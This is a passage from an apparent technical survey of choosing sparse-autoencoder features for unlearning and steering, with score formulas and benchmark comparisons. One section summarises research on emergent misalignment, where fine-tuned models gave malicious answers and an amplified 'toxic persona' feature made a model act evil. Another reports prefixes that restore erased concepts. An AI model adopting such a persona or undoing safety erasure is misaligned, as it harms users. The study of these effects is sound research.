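| | ELM | 27.8 | 40.5 | 35.8 | 0.14 |
| | RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 0.76 |
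| | CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 | 0.92 |

CRISP removed about as much as the best alternative in Gemma and more in Llama, with clearly less damage to general biology knowledge. Fluency still fell by more than a third in Llama, a drop the multiple-choice scores would not have shown. CRISP's advantage was smaller on hacking questions, partly because there was less to remove. Gemma answered only 33.9% of these correctly before CRISP and 27.3% after.

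This comparison tests the whole method, including the fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much the choice of features contributed. The selected features mostly look right. Two in Gemma had labels about flowers and financial crises, but Ashuach and colleagues found that the "flower" feature was also active on text about viral replication, and the "financial crisis" feature on text about poisoning and terrorism. A search by label would have missed both. They say the labels may be incomplete or the features may mix several concepts. If the features mix concepts, suppressing them everywhere could also affect text about flowers or banking, so it makes sense to restrict the suppression to target texts. Ashuach and colleagues also warn that some of the knowledge may remain in other parts of the model.

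### Detecting a concept without suppressing it

Features that detect a concept well can still work poorly for removing it. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) showed this in diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. Each activation vector in such a model corresponds to a patch of the image, so an SAE can show where the model is drawing a horse.

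Existing methods erase the horse by multiplying the horse features' activations by a negative number or by subtracting the features' directions. Both interventions are stronger than zero ablation, because weaker ones often left part of the object in the image. But the stronger interventions also produced vectors unlike any the model normally computes. At the middle strength used, a method called SAeUron pushed 27.6% of the values outside their normal range, and an SAE on the image model SDXL Turbo pushed 83.7% outside it.

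Cassano and colleagues used the same features only to find the patches containing the object, then overwrote those patches with vectors from elsewhere in the same image. They tested this replacement on SAeUron, the SDXL Turbo SAE, and two sets of SAEs trained with labels, G-SAE and SAEmnesia. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) designed *SAEmnesia* to tie each concept to a single feature, because concepts spread over several features are harder to remove. "Erased" below is the percentage of images in which a classifier no longer recognised the object, and "artifacts" is the percentage that a vision model judged to be visibly corrupted.

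| SAE | Erased: steering | Erased: replacing | Artifacts: steering | Artifacts: replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2 | 85.4 | 57.0 | 16.3 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7 | 91.4 | 49.8 | 15.5 |
| G-SAE | 78.1 | 94.0 | 43.1 | 22.5 |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | 13.9 | 14.4 | 61.0 | 8.0 |

Without any erasure, 1% to 2% of images had artifacts. A corrupted image can count as a successful erasure because the classifier doesn't recognise the erased object in it. The artifact figures for steering may be too low. In a sample of 150 images, 18 people found artifacts in 90.7% of those steered with SAEmnesia, while the vision model had found them in 39.5%.

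Detection was also incomplete. With SAeUron, replacing only the patches where the selected features were active erased the object in 49.1% of images. Replacing their immediate neighbours as well raised this to 85.4%. The neighbouring patches apparently held enough information to redraw the object, even though the selected features weren't active there.

These results are for images and strong negative steering, so they don't show that zeroing a feature in a language model would do similar harm. But Cassano and colleagues cite a language-model experiment in which editing features to control refusals lowered performance on unrelated tasks, whichever features the researchers edited. Patch replacement has no obvious equivalent for text, because swapping one word's vector for another's would probably break the sentence. A feature that detects the concept well could still be used to trigger something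 else, such as rewriting the reply.

Replacement did not make the erasure secure either. When Cassano and colleagues searched for five-token prefixes that would bring the object back, the share of images with the object erased fell from 84.6% to 28.3% for SAeUron and from 83.7% to 34.2% for steering.

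## Testing candidates by amplifying them

Amplification tests whether a candidate feature can bring the concept into text that would otherwise lack it. Unlike ablation, it works even on prompts where the feature is inactive.

### Why a feature can detect a word without producing it

Some features record which word the model has just read, and later layers use this information to predict the next word. If you amplify such a feature, the model continues as if it had just read the recorded word, and may never write that word itself.

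Arad and colleagues found a feature like this at layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model, where it is strongly active on "primary". They amplified it after the words "She saw a". At medium strength, the model wrote about a teacher, which they count as no effect, though a teacher may already hint at a school. At high strength, the model repeatedly wrote "school", as if completing the phrase "primary school". A feature for the word "sorry" could fail in the same way, producing "for the inconvenience" with no apology before it.

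A feature at layer 22 has a decoder direction that points to forms of the word "hair", but it is most active on other words. When the feature was amplified to a suitable strength, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd, "her hair a mess, but her hair was hers". When the strength was too high, the model just repeated "hair".

Amplifying a feature can push the model's answer in the opposite direction from the one its activations would predict. Guo and colleagues picked the features whose activations were most strongly associated with the model's answers, then moved each one up and down by a quarter of its standard deviation. The association was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effect of steering, and the two had opposite signs in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting. The gap in size would probably be smaller for an average feature, because these features were chosen for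 their extreme associations.

### The input score and the output score

Arad and colleagues proposed two scores to tell features like "primary" from features like "hair". Both start with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to a vector from an earlier layer to show which tokens it would favour if no later layer changed it. For a decoder direction, this is the same calculation as VocabProj. The 20 highest-scoring tokens form the feature's list, ℓ.

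The input score measures how often the feature is most active on its own listed tokens. Arad and colleagues took between 20 and 100 activating sentences per feature from Neuronpedia and found the token with the highest activation in each. If *T* is the collection of these tokens, then:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

A feature that peaks on a form of "primary" in 37 of 45 sentences, with all those forms on its list, would score 0.82.

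The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes a listed token likely. The model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", which gives little reason to expect any particular topic. Arad and colleagues then raise the feature's activation by 10 times the largest activation of any feature at that point. They find the listed token that now ranks highest, ℓ*, and combine its rank *r* with its probability *p*, where |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary:

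$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r(\ell^*)}{|V|}\right) p(\ell^*), \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

The rank has little effect in practice. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, a token ranked 2,560th loses only 1% of its value, so the score nearly equals the probability of the most likely listed token.

| Feature | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| "primary" (layer 8) | 0.82 | 0.000005 |
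| "hair" (layer 22) | 0 | 0.81 |

On a neutral prompt the normal value is close to zero, so one amplified run per feature is enough. Each run took about six seconds on one GPU, so a shortlist of 50 candidates would take five minutes and a dictionary of 16,384 features about 27 hours.

A useful feature can also appear to have no effect on the neutral prompt. For example, a feature that makes apologies more likely in replies to complaints might not produce one after "In my experience,", because few people would apologise at that point. DAFI, the labelling agent described earlier, avoids this problem by amplifying each feature in text that already activates it.

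### Which layers contain output features

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores but near-zero output scores. In the last third, input scores fell to near zero and output scores rose. Features in the layers between tended to score low on both.

A feature in a middle layer may still have an effect even if its output score is low. The logit lens skips the later layers, and the feature may act through them on words that aren't on its list.

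To test whether the output score predicts steering, they generated up to 20 tokens after each of 50 openings, such as "I believe that". They defined generation success as the average number of listed tokens per text. For each feature, they chose the strength with the highest ratio of generation success to perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to a language model. They also ruled out strengths that gave more than three listed tokens per text. This limit matters because text such as "hair hair hair" can have low perplexity, since each repetition is easy to predict.

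Without filtering, average generation success was about 0.5 to 0.6. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised generation success by about 0.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference.

Part of the gain comes from depth, because features from the later layers averaged about 0.8 even without filtering by score. The experiment also favours the output score, since the score and generation success count the same 20 tokens. It shows that one run on one prompt helps predict what the model writes after other prompts, but it doesn't test whether the score helps someone who chose a concept in advance. Filtering also raised scores on AXBENCH (see "How well each selection method predicts control").

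Jørgensen and Hansen used the output score to filter their matches between features and Stack Exchange tags, with a threshold of 0.001. But when they only compared activations with tags, they still found features that caused the tagged topics. The output score may therefore add less when the examples already identify a feature well.

### Features that produce associated words

Most features scored high on one measure at most, but a few scored high on both. Arad and colleagues call these hybrid features. When they amplified them, the model often wrote a word that commonly goes with the feature's main word:

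| Main word | Layer | Input score | Output score | Word in the steered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "have" | 3 | 0.91 | 0.13 | "been" |
| "entered" | 13 | 0.78 | 0.39 | "into" |
| "long" | 17 | 0.87 | 0.35 | "term" |
| "contact" | 18 | 0.87 | 0.22 | "lenses" |
| "missions" | 20 | 0.87 | 0.30 | "statement" |

They checked this pattern with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

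$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y) = \log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Features with high input scores produced words with higher pointwise mutual information (PMI) with their main word, whether or not their output scores were high. Features with high output scores and low input scores had a negative average PMI. These features mostly make the model write the main word itself, and in ordinary text a word rarely follows itself. The check covered only 100 to 200 word pairs per model.

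The "contact" feature gets a fairly high output score because "lenses" is also among its 20 listed tokens. The score uses only the highest-ranked token, so a single associated word is enough. It therefore makes sense to check which listed token became likely for each candidate with a high output score. If you wanted the model to talk about contacting people, "lenses" would rule the feature out.

### Change in token confidence

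*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* proposes a score that doesn't use a word list. It measures how much amplifying a feature changes the model's certainty about the next token. If *p*₍₁₎ to *p*₍ₖ₎ are the *k* largest next-token probabilities, then:

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_{(i)}, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k^{\text{amplified}} - C_k^{\text{normal}}$$

The experiments used *k* = 1, so only the most likely token counts. The change is log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 if that token's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and +1.39 if it falls from 0.2 to 0.05. The selection treats both as signs of influence, so it takes features from both ends of the ranking, either the top one to five at each end or a larger share of up to 20%.

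The team then steered with each of these groups and kept the best one for each dictionary, so the reported gains over the output score depend partly on this selection. A group of two to ten features may also contain no features related to the concept you want.

The main text describes multiplying the feature's activation by a factor while leaving the other features unchanged, but the appendix says the other features are kept at zero, so anyone repeating the test will need to choose between the two. Multiplication also has no effect on a feature that is inactive on the prompt, so it seems safer to set each candidate to a fixed positive value.

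### Influence is not a match to the concept

The output score and the change in token confidence both measure a feature's influence, but neither takes into account the concept you want to control. The "hair" feature has an output score of 0.81 whether you are looking for a feature for hair or for apologies. You therefore need a separate check that the feature matches your concept.

Suppose a customer-service model rarely apologises. After "Your parcel arrived broken, and we are", its likeliest next word is "sending", with a probability of 0.20, and "sorry" has a probability of 0.02. You amplify three features, with these invented results:

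| Feature | Likeliest next token | Output score | Δ*C*₁ | Change in P("sorry") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | "hair" (0.81) | 0.81 | −1.40 | −0.02 |
| Disruptive | "," (0.81) | 0 | −1.40 | −0.02 |
| Apology | "sorry" (0.20) | 0.18 | 0 | +0.18 |

The disruptive feature makes the model write a comma where none belongs. The comma isn't on the feature's list, so the feature's output score is zero, but its change in confidence is as large as the hair feature's. The apology feature has no change in confidence, because "sorry" replaces "sending" as the most likely word, with the same probability.

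A feature that merely disrupts the text can cause a large change in confidence. This is a realistic risk, since even randomly chosen features badly damaged the model's answers in Cho and colleagues' control experiment. The output score gives some protection because a listed token has to become likely, but a feature that makes the model repeat one listed word endlessly can still score highly.

The last column of the table suggests a simple alternative, which is to write your own list of words for the concept, amplify each candidate on prompts where the concept could naturally appear, and measure the change in the total probability of those words. This doesn't work for concepts without typical words, such as flattery. For those, a person or another model has to judge the generated text.

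You can also amplify random directions of the same length. If they change the model's confidence as much as the candidate does, the candidate's score is not evidence that its effect is specific. Screening candidates may eventually take less compute. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) is about predicting the side effects of steering before running the intervention.

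### Whether the effect is the same in every context

Testing a feature on one prompt doesn't show what it does on others. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistent features' effects are at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using three dictionaries of about 65,000 features each. The experiments removed features rather than amplifying them.

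For each feature, they took up to 64 contexts in which it was active. In each context they ran the model on the dictionary's reconstruction with and without the feature, and recorded the change in every token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities. This gives one long vector of changes per context. After scaling each vector to length 1, they computed the average similarity between the vectors **v** from *n* contexts:

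$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} \mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_k$$

If removing a feature lowers only the score of "France" in every context, all the vectors are the same and *C* is 1. Removing a feature that helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt might lower the score of "apple" in one context and "car" in another. These vectors are perpendicular, so *C* is 0, even though the feature does the same job each time. Hoang and colleagues required *C* to be at least 0.80 before they described a feature as having a single consistent direction. For the other features, they looked for other patterns, such as effects that vary along only a few directions.

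They compared two kinds of feature. "Value-like" features came from a task about facts, in which changing the features should change the country that the model gives for a city but not other facts, such as its language. "Pointer-like" features were active on at least 90% of examples in tasks where the answer depends on the prompt, such as copying a word or applying an invented rule. These are the totals over the three dictionaries:

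| Pattern of effects | Value-like | Pointer-like |
|---|---|---|
| Single consistent direction | 25 | 3 |
| A few directions | 2,032 | 3 |
| Opposite or separate directions | 26 | 0 |
| No clear pattern | 8,549 | 233 |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

The pointer-like total covers four tasks and counts some features more than once. It includes 233 features without a clear pattern. Hoang and colleagues classed 74 of these as diffuse, and the other 159 did not fit any of their categories.

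Pointer-like features can still be important to the model. On a task that required the model to label certain words, removing nine features from one dictionary lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing random sets of nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. Hoang and colleagues suggest that controlling copying and similar operations may require an intervention that adapts to the prompt.

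Few features were consistent, but some of the others may still be useful for steering, because the similarity measure covers the whole vocabulary and someone who is steering may care about only a few words. Suppose removing a feature always lowers "France" but also changes many other words differently each time. If the "France" part makes up half of each vector's squared length and the rest is unrelated between contexts, *C* is only 0.5. The feature would fail the test even though its effect on "France" is reliable. The results also come from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a middle layer, and output scores were low in the middle layers. Still, it seems unwise to choose a feature after amplifying it on only one prompt.

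### How OpenAI found features behind emergent misalignment

To find "persona" features, OpenAI researchers ranked candidates by activation and tested them by amplification. Their work built on a finding by Betley and colleagues that GPT-4o, after being fine-tuned on code with security flaws, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect with flawed code and with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They wanted to know what had changed inside the model.

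They defined misalignment as showing an intent to harm or control people, or promoting illegal or unethical acts. A grader model applied this definition to answers to 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The search then had five steps:

1. Train a dictionary of 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model.
2. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 questions and compute how much each feature's average activation rose after fine-tuning. Average the increases over nine misaligned models and keep the top 1,000 features.
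3. Add each of the 1,000 decoder directions to the original model at a strength of 0.4, where 1 is the typical size of an activation vector in that layer. Keep the 40 features that produce the most misalignment.
4. Try 15 strengths for each of the 40, from 0.05 to 0.75, and use the highest at which no more than 10% of answers are incoherent. Keep the 10 features that cause the most misalignment.
5. Subtract these directions in the misaligned models and check that misalignment falls.

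Subtracting the directions reduced misalignment, which is useful additional evidence because the team had selected the features for their effect on the original model.

Unlike the output score, this test takes the concept into account, because the grader scores misalignment whatever words the model uses. The grader also had separate categories for incoherent, absurd and off-topic answers, so a feature that only disrupted the text would not have scored well. The test takes much more compute, since step 3 requires 44,000 answers even with a single answer per question.

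The table lists the ten features with two ranks for each. The first rank is based on how much the feature's activation rose on the 44 questions. For the second, Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking using 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the questions.

| Feature | Rank on the questions | Rank on the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
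| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing reviews | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

The toxic persona feature had the strongest effect, but nine other features had larger increases in activation, and none of those nine made the final list of ten. If Wang and colleagues had steered with only the top 100 features, they would have found four of the ten. The activation ranking was therefore good for narrowing 2.1 million features to 1,000, but poor for picking the best of those 1,000.

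The ranking on fine-tuning data put eight of the ten features in its top 1,000, including the four about toxic or sarcastic characters. This suggests that the first stage of a search can work without prompts that reveal the behaviour. The steering stage still needs a way to measure the behaviour.

Wang and colleagues used several kinds of evidence to interpret the toxic persona feature. In ordinary documents, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats, on offensive passages and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). It separated jailbreaks that assign the model a new character from harmless prompts (AUROC 0.96) and from other jailbreaks (AUROC 0.93). The logit lens gave words such as "killing" and "assault", and amplifying the feature made the model answer like a comically evil character. These findings agree, so the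 feature seems both to detect a kind of character and to make the model adopt it.

Amplifying different features caused different kinds of misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while the sarcasm and satire feature did lead to factual errors. Someone who measured only the overall misalignment score could mistake these features for duplicates.

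They also tested the toxic persona feature without generating text, by amplifying it in the original model and measuring the model's loss on the fine-tuning datasets. The loss fell on every set of bad advice and rose on almost every set of good advice, so amplifying the feature made bad advice more probable. You could do the same with a contrast set for any concept. If amplifying a feature lowers the loss on texts with apologies but not on matched texts without them, it makes apologies more probable rather than simply disrupting the model.

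Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively straightforward. They already knew about the misbehaviour, a grader could detect it easily, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the relevant features were likely to stand out. They also used the same 44 questions to rank the features and to measure the effects of steering, which probably somewhat inflates the measured effects.

The search also considered only features whose activation had risen. Fine-tuning might weaken a feature that supports refusals or empathy, and this ranking would miss it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) takes both the 200 largest increases and the 200 largest decreases for each subject of fine-tuning. It then narrows these down by hand using the features' labels, favouring those about jailbreaks, toxic or deceptive language, mockery and refusals. This requires much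 less steering, but a person reading labels would probably have rejected "first-person narrative" and "miscellaneous fiction", which OpenAI found only by amplifying them.

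## How well each selection method predicts control

The searches described so far rank features by what activates them, their labels or their effect on the output. Comparing these rankings requires a single measure of control applied to many concepts. The main comparisons use AXBENCH, which Wu and colleagues released in January 2025.

### How AXBENCH scores steering

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from Neuronpedia's feature labels, 500 for each of four layers in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Every concept therefore comes with a feature, the one whose label supplied it. They tested detection on labelled texts, as described earlier, and tested steering in five steps for each concept:

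1. Draw ten instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a public collection of requests to chatbots.
2. Have the model respond to each one in up to 128 tokens, at each of 14 steering strengths.
3. Have a judge model rate each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (*C*), for being relevant to the instruction (*I*) and for fluency (*F*).
4. Combine the three ratings with a harmonic mean.
5. Choose the best strength on five of the instructions and report the score on the other five.

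$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}, \qquad S = 0 \text{ if any rating is } 0$$

Suppose the concept is apologising and the instruction is "How do I boil an egg?"

| Response | *C* | *I* | *F* | Ordinary mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises for a late reply, then explains how to boil an egg | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Explains, with an awkward "sorry" at the end | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
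| Explains without apologising | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Repeats "sorry" until it runs out of tokens | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

An ordinary mean would give the third response 1.33, even though the steering had no visible effect. The harmonic mean gives steering a score of zero if it is too weak to bring in the concept or strong enough to ruin the text.

The lowest possible score above zero is 1, for a response rated 1 on everything. So if a method averages 0.165, at most 16.5% of its responses scored above zero.

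### Better detection without better steering

Wu and colleagues steered with the feature whose label supplied the concept, and separately with the feature that had the highest AUROC on their 144 training examples. They compared both with methods that need no dictionary:

- A difference-in-means vector is the average activation vector on the positive examples minus the average on the negative ones.
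- A linear probe learns a direction that separates the two sets.
- ReFT-r1, their own method, also learns one direction, but its training rewards both detection and steering.
- LoRA fine-tunes the model through a small set of added weights.
- For prompting, another language model writes a prompt that tells the model to include the concept.

These are averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
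|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature with the highest AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

Choosing the feature by AUROC raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but left steering almost unchanged. The AUROC feature steered slightly worse than the labelled one in three of the four layers. In concept-by-concept comparisons, it steered better 48.8% of the time, counting ties as half.

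Detection scores also predict steering poorly for directions found without a dictionary. The linear probe detected concepts about as well as ReFT-r1 did, but its steering score was less than a fifth as high.

AUROC selection may also have failed because of the examples, which word counts alone separate about as well as the selected features do. The result is strong evidence against picking the top feature on a contrast set like this one, but weaker evidence against contrastive search with well-matched examples.

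The labelled features also did badly, even though they had the advantage of being tested on concepts taken from their own labels. Their detection score of 0.695 means that many features responded poorly to text written to fit their labels. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the weak SAE results to the labels, which they say tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract patterns. For Gemma 2 2B, they also had to use dictionaries trained on the base model, because none existed for the instruction-tuned version.

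ReFT-r1 steers the same way as an SAE feature, by adding a multiple of one direction at one layer, but it scored more than three times as high. So for many of these concepts, that layer has a direction that steers well. Either the dictionary has no feature close to that direction or neither selection method found the feature. The AXBENCH results are consistent with both explanations.

The difference-in-means vector beat the labelled features in each model, and its lead was largest in the earlier layer (0.297 against 0.177 in the 2B model, and 0.322 against 0.191 in the 9B model). In the later layer its lead was small (0.178 against 0.151 in the 2B model, and 0.158 against 0.140 in the 9B model).

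### Filtering features by output score

Arad and colleagues argued that SAEs did badly on AXBENCH because of how Wu and colleagues selected the features. They took the concept–feature pairs for layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, removed those whose feature had a low output score, and steered with the rest.

| Pairs kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
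| At least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| At least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| At least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| All pairs | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| All pairs, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Arad and colleagues describe a nearly threefold improvement, comparing the top row with the bottom one. But their run without a filter also scored 1.5 times as high as the original at layer 20 and 2.8 times as high at layer 31. Compared with that run, the filter improved steering by a factor of about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

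Arad and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered scores rose because they had sampled different instructions or because judge models are unstable. Wu and colleagues used Alpaca-Eval for every concept, while Arad and colleagues used it only for code concepts. For mathematical concepts they used school maths problems, and a response to one of these may well include a mathematical concept without any steering. For text concepts they used Dolly, another public collection of instructions. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

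A change in the arithmetic probably mattered as well. Wu and colleagues compute the harmonic mean for each response and then average the results. Arad and colleagues average each rating over the five test responses first, then take the harmonic mean of the three averages. Suppose a feature gets its concept into only one of five responses, and that response ignores the instruction:

| | Response 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
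|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Instruction | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Fluency | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

Wu and colleagues' method gives 0 because every response fails. Averaging first instead gives the harmonic mean of 0.4, 1.6 and 2, which is 0.83. Averaging first never lowers a score, and it raises the score most when different responses fail in different ways.

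This makes the comparison with other methods unreliable. Arad and colleagues report that filtered features score 0.470 at layer 31, against 0.401 for ReFT-r1, but the ReFT-r1 figure comes from the stricter calculation. Their unfiltered features nearly match ReFT-r1, at 0.387. Their comparison between filtered and unfiltered features is sound, and it shows that the output score helps predict which pairs will steer, more clearly at layer 20 than at layer 31.

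### Label quality and steering

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tests whether well-labelled features are a safer choice for steering, using 90 dictionaries that cover three models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. For each dictionary, the team averaged the label scores of 100 features, then steered with those features, using their own labels as the concepts, and averaged their AXBENCH scores.

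They compared the two averages with Kendall's rank correlation. For every pair of dictionaries, you check whether the one with the better labels also steers better. Without ties, the correlation is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The result was 0.298 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the dictionary with the better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

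Part of this link may come from sparsity. Here are the correlations among dictionaries with about the same number of active features per token:

| Active features per token | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

The average is 0.17, and its interval (−0.03 to 0.36) includes zero. Each column covers only 15 dictionaries, so the individual figures are rough. The trend suggests that label scores may be somewhat informative for dictionaries as sparse as *Qwen-Scope*, which keeps 50 or 100 features active, and uninformative for much denser ones.

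These correlations help someone choose a dictionary, but label scores worked less well for choosing features within one. When the team steered with only the 10% of features that had the best label scores, the average steering score fell by 35% for Gemma 2 2B and 19% for Gemma 2 9B, but rose by 10% for Qwen 2.5 3B.

Two of the team's examples suggest why. A feature for the symbol "pi" in mathematics had a perfect label score but a steering score of 0. Another feature, labeled "words related to actions or processes in various contexts", had a label score of only 0.57 but a steering score of 1.32. When the team amplified it, the model wrote about a shop planning to open a new branch.

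Almost any sentence contains a word for an action, so that output would fit the label even without steering. A vague label predicts activations poorly, which lowers its label score, but it also makes a high concept rating easy to get. This could hide or even reverse a real link between good labels and good steering. Rating unsteered outputs against the same labels would show how many points they get without steering.

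### The 52.52% gain from token confidence

The same team found that features with a large change in token confidence steered better than features with a high output score. They report an average improvement of 52.52%, but their average scores for the three models imply about 30%:

| Model | No selection | Output score | Token confidence | Gain over output score | Difference between gains over no selection |
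|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 | 41% | 146.28 − 74.87 = 71.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 | 37% | 132.89 − 70.43 = 62.46 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 | 13% | 103.73 − 80.03 = 23.70 |
| Average | | | | 30% | 52.52 |

The last column shows how the published figure was calculated. The team computed each method's percentage gain over steering with no selection, subtracted one gain from the other, and averaged the differences. The result is 52.52 percentage points of the unselected score, not a 52.52% improvement over the output score.

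A gain of 30% would still be useful, and the difference over all 90 dictionaries was statistically significant (0.079, with an interval from 0.026 to 0.131). But the output score did better in 3 of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design, in one case by 0.389 to 0.143. The gain also depends on *k*, the number of top tokens in the confidence measure. The team used *k* = 1, which did best in their tests. The advantage over the output score shrinks to 5% on Gemma 2 2B with *k* = 10 and to 3% on Qwen with *k* = 5.

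The team tried groups of several sizes and kept the best one for each dictionary, which can produce a large gain by itself. Suppose a dictionary's features have steering scores with a mean of 0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If you drew nine separate groups of five features at random and kept the best, its average would be about 0.34. The real groups overlap, which weakens the effect, but the best of nine random groups would still be a better baseline than no selection. The output-score groups had the same sizes as the winning token-confidence groups, so their sizes were not chosen to suit the output score.

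As noted in the previous section, a large change in confidence could also come from features that merely disrupt the text. This was not a general problem at the tuned strengths, because ratings for relevance to the instruction stayed between about 1.5 and 2 after selection.

After selection by token confidence, the correlation between label scores and steering fell to 0.08 (interval −0.06 to 0.22). The preprint's figure of −0.07 was for a different quantity, the percentage gain from selection. The team conclude that label quality does not predict steering among the most effective features. That may be right, but noise could also have lowered the correlation, because an average over a handful of features is much noisier than an average over 100, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero.

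### Matching features to tags that people wrote

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published the strongest case for choosing features by examples. They matched features in Gemma 2 9B to tags from eleven Stack Exchange forums and steered the model with the best matches. Prompting still worked better, but on several forums the features steered about as well as LoRA had in AXBENCH, where LoRA scored around 0.6 on this model.

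This rerun is more convincing than the others. Jørgensen and Hansen scored each response separately, as Wu and colleagues did. When they steered with 100 random features and used the Neuronpedia labels as concepts, their scores were about as low as those Wu and colleagues had reported, so the improvement does not seem to come from an easier test. They also tuned their method on one layer and seven forums, and it worked on another layer and the remaining four forums.

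Better concepts explain some of the improvement. "Baseball" is easier to work into a reply than many feature labels, and prompting also scored higher with the tags than with Neuronpedia's labels. But features gained more than prompting on the concept rating and nearly matched prompting there. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that their selected features still steered better than random ones when they went back to the features' Neuronpedia labels, so matching by examples had found better features as well as better names for them.

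This was true even without the output score, which improved results only modestly. Arad and colleagues concluded that activations on input text predict steering poorly, but these results suggest this isn't true in general. AXBENCH's AUROC selection also used examples, but they were 144 synthetic texts per concept, whereas each tag here had at least 50 real posts, plus the forum's other posts for contrast. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

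Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. Wu and colleagues also chose a strength for each concept in AXBENCH, which Jørgensen and Hansen misread as using one strength for all features. Jørgensen and Hansen did tune more carefully, with 20 instructions per feature instead of 10 and with repeated cross-validation, which may have helped a little.

The judge sometimes gave a concept rating of 0 to text that was clearly about the concept. In a small trial, students rated some aspects more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear evidence that the judge was biased towards one method. The absolute scores may therefore be somewhat too low.

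### What dropping concepts does to the average

The reruns by Arad and colleagues, by Jørgensen and Hansen and by the token-confidence team have something in common. They keep the pairs of features and concepts that look promising, drop the rest and report the average for those that remain. Suppose a search returns one feature for each of ten concepts, with these steering scores:

| Concept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
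|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average is 0.30. A filter that keeps only the first three raises it to 0.87 but doesn't find a better feature for any concept. If you wanted to control concept 8, you would learn from the filter only that this feature won't do it.

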